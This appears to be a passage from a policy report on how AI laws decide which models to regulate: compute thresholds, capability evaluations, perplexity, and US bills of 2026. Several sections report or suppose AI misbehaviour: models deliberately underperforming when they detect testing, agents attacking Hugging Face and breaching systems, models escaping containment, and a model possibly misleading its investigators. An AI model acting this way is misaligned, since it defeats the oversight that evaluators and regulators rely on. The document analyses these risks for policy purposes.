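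If agents take over research work, research labour in the second equation will depend partly on compute. The cluster that trained the largest Llama 3 could serve about 330,000 people at once, or run as many agents. By comparison, Anthropic's pay figures imply a staff of about 5,300. Many agents might still be worth less than one good researcher, and they would need more chips to run their experiments. But a company with more chips could run both more agents and more experiments.

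Automating research would therefore strengthen the triad, because compute would replace some of the talent that now produces better algorithms. Chip export controls would limit a country's research workforce as well as its training runs, and visas would matter less. Training compute thresholds wouldn't cover most of the computation used for automated research, because it doesn't train a model. A laboratory could run hundreds of thousands of research agents for a year without bringing its next model closer to a threshold, unless the agents' outputs became training data.

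## Evaluations: measuring capability directly

The triad of data, algorithms and compute leaves out post-training, scaffolds, deployment and researchers, all of which change what AI can do or how much harm it causes. It also leaves out evaluations, which test what a model can do but don't change it. Evaluations matter because the triad covers only causes of capability, and a legislator who knows only the causes has to guess how capable a model is.

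Evaluations have some indirect influence on capability. Developers keep or drop training methods according to test scores, and tasks that a program can check also serve as training material. But regulators are mainly interested in evaluations as measurements.

### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and where they would get stuck without help. For example, a criminal with modest skills who wants to break into a company's network can already buy malicious software, but may not be able to find a flaw in an unfamiliar system and carry out the many steps that follow. The evaluation should measure how much an AI model helps with those tasks, not its general knowledge of computer security.

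The evaluators then build a set of tasks. For this threat, they might copy a typical company network onto isolated computers, plant weaknesses in it and put a file at the end of the attack path. A program can check whether the model reached the file and record how far it got. The AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack can show partial progress in this way.

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out what the model can do. Developers train their public models to refuse many requests for help with hacking, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. Evaluators therefore prefer a version with fewer safeguards. Developers sometimes give such versions to CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Evaluators also give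 the model suitable tools, a large token budget and repeated attempts, and may train it further on similar tasks.

Suppose the test has 100 tasks, and the developer decided in advance that a model able to solve 40 percent of such tasks needs stronger safeguards. The model solves 35. If the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the standard error of that score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.048

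The 95 percent range is about two standard errors on either side, or roughly 26 to 44 percent, so the developer can't rule out that the model belongs above the line. With 1,000 tasks the range would shrink to about 32 to 38 percent, but realistic hacking tasks take skilled people a long time to build. An easier precaution is to set a lower line, perhaps at 25 percent, above which the developer must either test more thoroughly or act as if the model had failed.

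The developer then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit it to selected customers or hold it back. The right decision depends on the score, but also on how well the safeguards work and how many people would have access.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A score shows what a model did with one set of prompts, tools and computing limits. Somebody else may find a better set-up later. Apart from luck, then:

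Measured score ≤ best score that any feasible set-up could produce

Evaluators can miss an attack that a model would probably complete if given more attempts. If a model has a 1 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, evaluators who let it try ten times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who lets it try 500 times has a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

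In experiments on real models by McFadyen and colleagues, a larger token limit added about 12 points on average on Humanity's Last Exam. A gain of that size would take the model in the hacking example from 35 percent to about 47, well above the developer's line, without any change to the model. On a software engineering test the average gain was close to zero, so evaluators can't add a standard correction to every score. Instead, they can plot the score against the computing budget. If it is still rising at the largest budget they can run, they haven't found the limit.

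Good evaluations depend on access as much as effort. In 2025, the evaluator METR wrote that it had too little time, and too little access to data and the model's reasoning, to make "robust capability assessments" of OpenAI's o3.

Scores can also overstate real danger. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the simulated network may have no defenders who notice the intruder and respond. The lower bound applies only to performance on the test's tasks, so an attacker could do worse against a real company.

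### Using a test as the trigger

If legislators worry about dangerous abilities and compute is only a crude proxy for them, it seems natural to base a law on the test instead. A model would fall under the law when it passed a set score, however much compute had gone into it. The proposal works only if four premises hold:

1. A valid test exists for the risk.
2. Someone can run it before the harm could occur.
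3. Regulators can trust the result.
4. There are enough qualified evaluators.

The first premise is closest to true for hacking, where a program can confirm that an attack worked. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or harmless procedures that volunteers attempt with and without a model's help. A high score on the questions may reflect textbook knowledge that isn't enough for the practical work. A low score is more reassuring, provided the evaluators did a good job of drawing out the model's abilities. Testing whether a model would escape human control is harder still, because the test must stand in for a situation that evaluators want to prevent. A law with only capability triggers would therefore cover some risks much better than others.

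Whether the second premise holds depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent. Evaluators can test a finished model before its public release, but the developer's staff may already be using it. Testing can itself cause harm, as it did in the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches of 2026. Testing a model partway through training gives an earlier warning but misses any abilities added by later post-training. Training compute has an advantage over testing because a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

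A developer's tests of its own model are hard to trust even when everyone is honest, because the developer chooses the scaffold and the budget and decides when to stop. If a high score brings extra duties, the developer has a reason to stop early, and it can do so without falsifying anything. Developers can also have commercial reasons to want high scores. One observer quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that laboratories have economic incentives to "trumpet their capabilities", and considers this another reason for the government to be able to test models itself.

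A model that can detect that it is being tested might behave more cautiously than usual or deliberately do worse. Evaluators can look for signs of this in its written reasoning and make tests resemble ordinary work, but neither method is certain to work. The effect can also make a model look less safe. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise and so did more damage than they might have otherwise. A compute threshold avoids this particular problem, because a model can't change how many operations its training took.

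### Too few evaluators

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shows how much work a careful inquiry can take. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigators had to understand the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $330 per agent. At the same rate, reviewing the 141,000 evaluation runs that Anthropic searched for similar incidents would cost about $47 million, though many of those runs were probably simpler.

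OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave the investigators free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for most of the reading. The model is from the same family as one involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The inquiry still gave outsiders a view of the incident that they would not otherwise have had. But it is weak evidence that independent evaluators can manage many such cases, because the money and the tools came from the developer.

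Europe has begun to build a body of experts that developers don't pay. The AI Act's scientific panel, established on June 1, 2026, has 60 members. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU as a whole, it can issue an alert that lets the Commission use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The Next Web notes that it is still unsettled who pays for the computing a large investigation needs.

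The supply of people is limited too, and they move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Since contributing to the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on frontier AI policy, one person has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI (Ziosi and colleagues). The state gains expertise when such people join it, but it has to compete for them with companies that can pay far more.

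### Deciding which models to test

Even if all four premises were true, somebody would have to choose which models to test. Epoch AI's database listed more than 3,700 models in mid-2025, including 33 known to have used at least 10^25 operations. If a thorough evaluation cost $100,000, testing all 3,700 would cost $370 million, and testing the 33 would cost $3.3 million. The difference supports Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a first filter.

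The cheap filter then limits how much the whole system can find. Suppose a compute threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous models, and the evaluations recognise 90 percent of those:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The regulator finds 72 percent of the dangerous models. Perfect evaluations would raise this only to 80 percent.

Full evaluations are expensive, which is a good reason to have a cheap trigger for deciding which models need one, but the trigger doesn't have to be compute alone. A short automated test costs far less and could identify capable models below the compute threshold. It would miss models whose abilities appear only after long elicitation, so it would work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

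### The voluntary federal reviews

On June 2, 2026, the US government adopted a capability trigger with no compute threshold. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. The order says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

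The benchmark covers only hacking, so the definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order had a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

Companies also find it harder to tell whether their models are covered. A developer can estimate its training compute, but the score that makes a model "covered" is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether models under development were likely to be included. The order lets them ask the government, so the first step depends on a developer choosing to come forward.

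Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but still hadn't made it public by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People briefed on the framework told reporters that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of the last two terms.

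The condition that a model be closed-source isn't in the order and has nothing to do with capability. Two models with the same score would be treated differently if only one had published weights. Open models were less advanced than the best American ones when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption, so reviewers with little time had some reason to look at closed models first. But a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, which makes testing before release more valuable for open models.

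Companies were to submit for review models that were as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Reviewers therefore see something close to what customers will use but have little time to ask for changes.

The government had begun such reviews before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists the government's work with Anthropic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and with OpenAI on GPT-5.6, as well as its early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only, citing the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Two weeks after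 those controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. The request is well documented, but the claim that OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on it. But it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, and repeatability is one of the main attractions of capability tests. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres,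 such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, which would address this concern without publishing the test. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

The order gave no role to CAISI, although the centre had already completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public lost one of its few independent sources of results, though the government may have gained access to more models in 2026.

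### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no technical trigger. It applies to the companies that signed it on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting on the federal reviews, is not among them. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

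The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the government's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

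The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors might check. Hiring early could help if the auditors advise on the standards, though they would then be judging rules they had helped write. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor.

An audit also may not include an evaluation. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without running any tests itself, which is roughly what Illinois will require from 2028. This kind of audit could reveal that a company skipped a test or ignored its result, but the auditor could detect weak elicitation only with the skill and access to try a better set-up.

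### What California needs in order to verify

California's SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and relies on public bodies to check what they report. Ziosi and colleagues defend this as a response to uncertainty. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies produce evidence can help legislators write better rules later.

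SB 53 is much stronger on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably but agree that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

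They identify several early choices that will affect how well the law works, including which companies it covers, how the state sorts incident reports and how detailed a developer's framework must be. The level of detail matters especially for evaluations. If a company writes only that it tests its models for dangerous hacking abilities, almost any test fulfills the promise. An outsider could check the claim properly if the company also stated the version of the model it tested, the safeguards it removed, the tools and token budget it allowed, the number of attempts and the score that would have changed its decision.

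Even a complete record of this kind would let California check only what the developer did. To find out whether a stronger effort would have produced a higher score, the state would need access to the model and people who can test it, either its own staff or the outside verifiers that its legislature voted in August 2026 to certify.

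## Drafts and proposals that use other measures

A thorough evaluation takes skilled people and access to the model, so some policymakers want a trigger that is easier to apply but tracks danger better than training compute does. The main candidates are the size of the company, the abilities of its models, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Two U.S. House drafts from mid-2026 keep the 10^26 compute threshold and add criteria for company size. Later drafts focus on who tests a model and who can stop its release.

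### Company size

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company because of features such as its spending on AI research. The law can then cover how the whole company handles risk, instead of regulating each model separately.

If a company trains twenty models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, no single model crosses the threshold in the state laws. Together the models take 10^27 operations, which cost about $700 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate. A test based on research spending could still cover the company. It would also count spending on experiments and on AI agents that do research, neither of which adds to a model's training total.

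A spending test misses dangers that cost little to create. A small laboratory may find a much more efficient method, or somebody may remove the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. The test can also cover too much, since a car maker may spend billions on self-driving software that poses no catastrophic risk.

Revenue and research spending pick out different companies. Revenue roughly indicates how widely people use a company's products and whether it can afford auditors. Research spending is a better sign of how advanced its models are. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own use might spend billions and earn almost nothing, so a revenue test could miss the kind of company that outsiders know least about.

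Accountants and tax authorities already check both figures, but companies have some freedom in how they classify costs. A company could record research as product engineering, or pay an outside firm to do it under another heading. It could also accept free computing time from an investor. Counting affiliates' figures, as the state laws do for revenue, prevents a company from lowering its own figures by dividing the work among its subsidiaries.

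### What a model can do

The Center for Data Innovation proposed in August 2026 that Congress tell CAISI to write a definition based on the abilities that create the relevant risks. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The definition would cover a capable model regardless of how its developer made it. Besides distillation, the center mentions quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision, and pruning, which removes parameters that matter little. Both make a model cheaper to run while keeping much of its ability, and neither needs a large training run.

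The center also wants the category to stay small, so that harmless models aren't subject to audits meant for exceptional ones. That aim may conflict with a definition based on risk. If 300 models can help a novice make a biological weapon, a definition based on that ability has to include all 300. A ranking limits the number, but it may leave out models that are just as dangerous as the ones it includes. China's draft export list, for example, covers only the ten most capable models in the world.

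Developers can evade any capability trigger by testing their models half-heartedly. If the trigger is set relative to the best model, a company can also evade it by hiding its strongest model. The best known score is then lower than it should be, so weaker models from rival companies count as close to the frontier.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set several hazard levels, instead of a single threshold, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The proposal is based on biosafety levels, under which laboratories that handle deadlier germs need stronger protection. With several levels, a slightly wrong test score might put a model one level too low without exempting it from regulation. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is very little time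 given how much experts disagree about which tests to trust.

### Perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

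To calculate it, researchers give a model a text of T tokens and record the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average loss and the perplexity are:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Perplexity = e^L

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

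Perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations because it reflects better data and better pre-training methods as well as more compute. A developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the usual compute comes under the same limit. Developers also track loss throughout pre-training, which gives a more continuous warning than a test of dangerous abilities, so a company could stop a run when it reached the agreed level.

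OpenAI had published its own record of pre-training loss eight days before the proposal. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They usually have the form:

L(C) = L₀ + a / C^b

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute C can remove, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. A sudden acceleration suggests that something else changed, such as the training method or the data, and a compute threshold would not detect a change in either of these.

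If the laboratories spaced the proposed limits one year apart at the earlier rate of progress, they would reach a new one about every seven weeks at the 2026 rate, which would leave little time to build and check safeguards. But METR's figure comes from one company's models, which OpenAI tested on its own code, and may not hold for other kinds of text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models support his first point, since o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o but predicts text hardly any better.

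A developer could game the measure by changing how the software divides text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.2 per token on a page split into 250 tokens, and another has a loss of 1.5 per token on the same page split into 200. Both have a total loss of 300, so they predict the page equally well, but their perplexities are 3.3 and 4.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

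Other tricks are harder to prevent. A developer could keep the kind of text that the test uses out of pre-training and add it in a later stage. It could also report the perplexity of the finished model, since post-training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A regulator would need to test the model at several stages, on private text that nobody had trained on.

Even an honestly reported perplexity figure has no natural threshold above or below which a model becomes superhuman or dangerous. Someone would have to link each level of perplexity to abilities that evaluators had observed, and that link would become less reliable whenever post-training improved. Perplexity could replace or supplement compute as an early filter, but evaluators would still have to do the later tests.

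### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that covered subjects from frontier models to AI education. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model much as California does, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

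The draft adds a revenue test even for the lightest duties. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and as a large one only if they had more than $500 million. A laboratory funded entirely by investors could therefore train a model of any size without having any duties under the draft, whereas the state laws impose some duties on a company with no revenue once it trains a model above the threshold.

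Some of the draft's duties go further than California's. A critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a model and any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. Large developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to audit them every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, whereas auditors in Illinois will check only whether a company follows its own plan. The head of CAISI could order extra audits, for example after an incident or a major change to a model. CAISI would recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2028, but Congress would decide on the compute threshold.

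The draft would also have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. That would probably have suspended most of the three state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought this clause made it harmful overall.

### The FRONTIER Act and its three tiers

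Seven weeks later, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the part on frontier models became a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold and again counts later training toward the total. It sorts companies above the threshold into three tiers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

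| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

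The bill is only partly entity-based regulation, because spending affects only companies that the compute threshold already covers. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill.

Among those companies, the spending test changes which ones have the heavier duties. A start-up that spent $1.2 billion over three years and had $60 million in revenue would be a large developer under the bill but not in California, while an established company that spent $300 million on AI and had $600 million in revenue last year would be large only in California. The federal test therefore follows research effort more closely than California's. But a company must pass both the spending and revenue tests to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory with $20 billion in spending and $40 million in revenue would stay there.

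The bill counts what a company spends on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for those costs. This closes some accounting loopholes. It also means that safety spending can move a company into a higher tier, although the effect is small for any company near a $1 billion threshold.

The bill's trigger counts the operations used in post-training, so, like the state laws, it can miss a large gain in ability from a little reinforcement learning. The bill does more about scaffolds and deployment. Adding a new feature to a model, letting customers fine-tune it, or releasing its weights can count as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new transparency report. The bill can therefore apply when a developer gives an old model powerful tools, even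 if no training took place. It doesn't impose this reporting duty on an outsider who builds a scaffold for the same model.

The bill also covers internal use. A large developer must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and usually send the government a summary of the risks every three months. For the largest companies, the verifier must examine internal use as well as public release. Losing control of a model counts as an incident even if no one is harmed, so the breaches of summer 2026 would be more likely to qualify under this definition than under California's. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, still wanted explicit language on containment after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

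### A threshold that can only rise

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. This would avoid the slow process in the American states, where only the legislature can change thresholds.

The restriction doesn't fit the bill's stated purpose for changing the thresholds. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when the bill passes will take 10^24 two years later, when the first review is due. At that review,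 the Under Secretary could only leave the threshold where it is or raise it.

Supporters of a rising threshold can reply that, as compute gets cheaper, harmless models from smaller companies will cross it. That is a good reason to include a power to raise the threshold, but it doesn't justify ruling out lowering it.

The same problem limits the bill's strongest power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But this power covers only models above 10^26 operations. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models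 it released in 2026 were at or below that level, so the Secretary couldn't use the power against them however dangerous they were.

The bill would make this the only way any part of the federal government could restrict a model above the threshold because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to the company's models without such a process.

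### What the verifiers would judge

Licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard doesn't depend on any input. It lets verifiers consider post-training, tools, the number of users and the quality of the safeguards together, which a count of operations doesn't allow.

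It could also permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 10 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so a verifier who only compared expected damage with benefits would approve the model. Many people would reject that bet, especially if the company collected most of the benefits and the public suffered the damage. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for the assessments, and the amount of risk permitted would depend heavily on them.

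Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favours competition among verifiers who answer for real-world results. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be careful, because they can lose their licence if models they approved prove inadequately protected. But the developer still chooses and pays its verifier, and a catastrophic failure might come too late for the loss of a licence to matter.

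### Anthropic's October draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said the bill reflected proposals it had promoted since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

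This test deals with danger directly, but officials could apply it only with good evidence. That evidence would come mainly from independent evaluators. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Safety advocates thought the draft too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out their objections:

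- Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no government standards. Bullock predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
- The Commerce Department could not block a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
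- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, but would not let the department write stronger rules later.

The last objection is the most serious for a technology that changes this fast. If evaluators found a better way to detect a danger, neither the department nor a state could require anyone to use it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

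The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. Anthropic had already lost the use of its models for more than two weeks because of one official's order, and independent judges would make arbitrary orders less likely. A court can also act quickly in an emergency. The draft's main flaw is that it requires the judge to weigh only one side's harms.

Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with going beyond the FRONTIER Act in some areas. The draft has good rules on company security, and it covers models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research, both of which a compute threshold misses. But it gives the government little power to act on what evaluators find.

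### Amodei's plan for pacing

The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

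The waiting period would slow automated research more as the research gets faster. Let c be the number of days between one model and the next without a wait, and w the length of the wait. If no useful work on the next model happens during the wait, then:

Slowdown = (c + w) / c

If a company needs 180 days to build each model, a wait of 60 to 90 days makes the cycle 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three to four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule needs no measure of compute, but it needs a definition of "much stronger". A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

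David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised Amodei's plan from the opposite direction to the safety advocates. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping rules to its own advantage. Heavy requirements do cost small competitors proportionately more, but the charge is weaker against a waiting period, which most affects the companies with the strongest models. Whether the plan protects Anthropic depends on details such as who must comply. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that the plan is bad for the public.

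### The bills of late 2026

By early December three more ambitious proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the summer drafts.

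Safety groups had asked for much of this in September. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations called for binding standards written by the government, independent examination before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

| Draft | Outside evaluation | Power to stop a model | Automated research | State laws on frontier AI |
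|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Licensed auditors for large developers | Court injunctions for violations | No direct limits | Suspended for three years where they regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | Temporary emergency orders | No direct limits | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
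| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators who certify themselves | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Some rules on its risks | Mostly overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Government may block dangerous models | No direct limits | Stronger laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release | No direct limits | Stronger laws remain |
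| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government may block release; emergency orders | Possible limits on growth; required human oversight | Stronger laws remain |

The revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to verifiers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model, so a developer would have to satisfy the government before releasing one. This reverses the usual burden, since under an emergency power officials have to show that a model is dangerous. A licence gives more protection when evidence is scarce, but every delay by the regulator also delays the company.

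The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. A test of the finished model shows the effect of its post-training, however little compute that took, and evaluators can try different scaffolds. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability can cover harm that testing missed, and it gives a company a reason to control its agents even when no rule covers them. But a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

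SAFE is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as one of its three sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 and the discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, whose party has often favoured a single national rule, also wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

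### Limits on growth

The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" used to develop them, and to keep to those limits. No earlier bill included this power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

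Unlike a trigger, this power would control how fast models improve. It could regulate either the models' capabilities or the data, algorithms and compute used to build them, and each approach has a different weakness.

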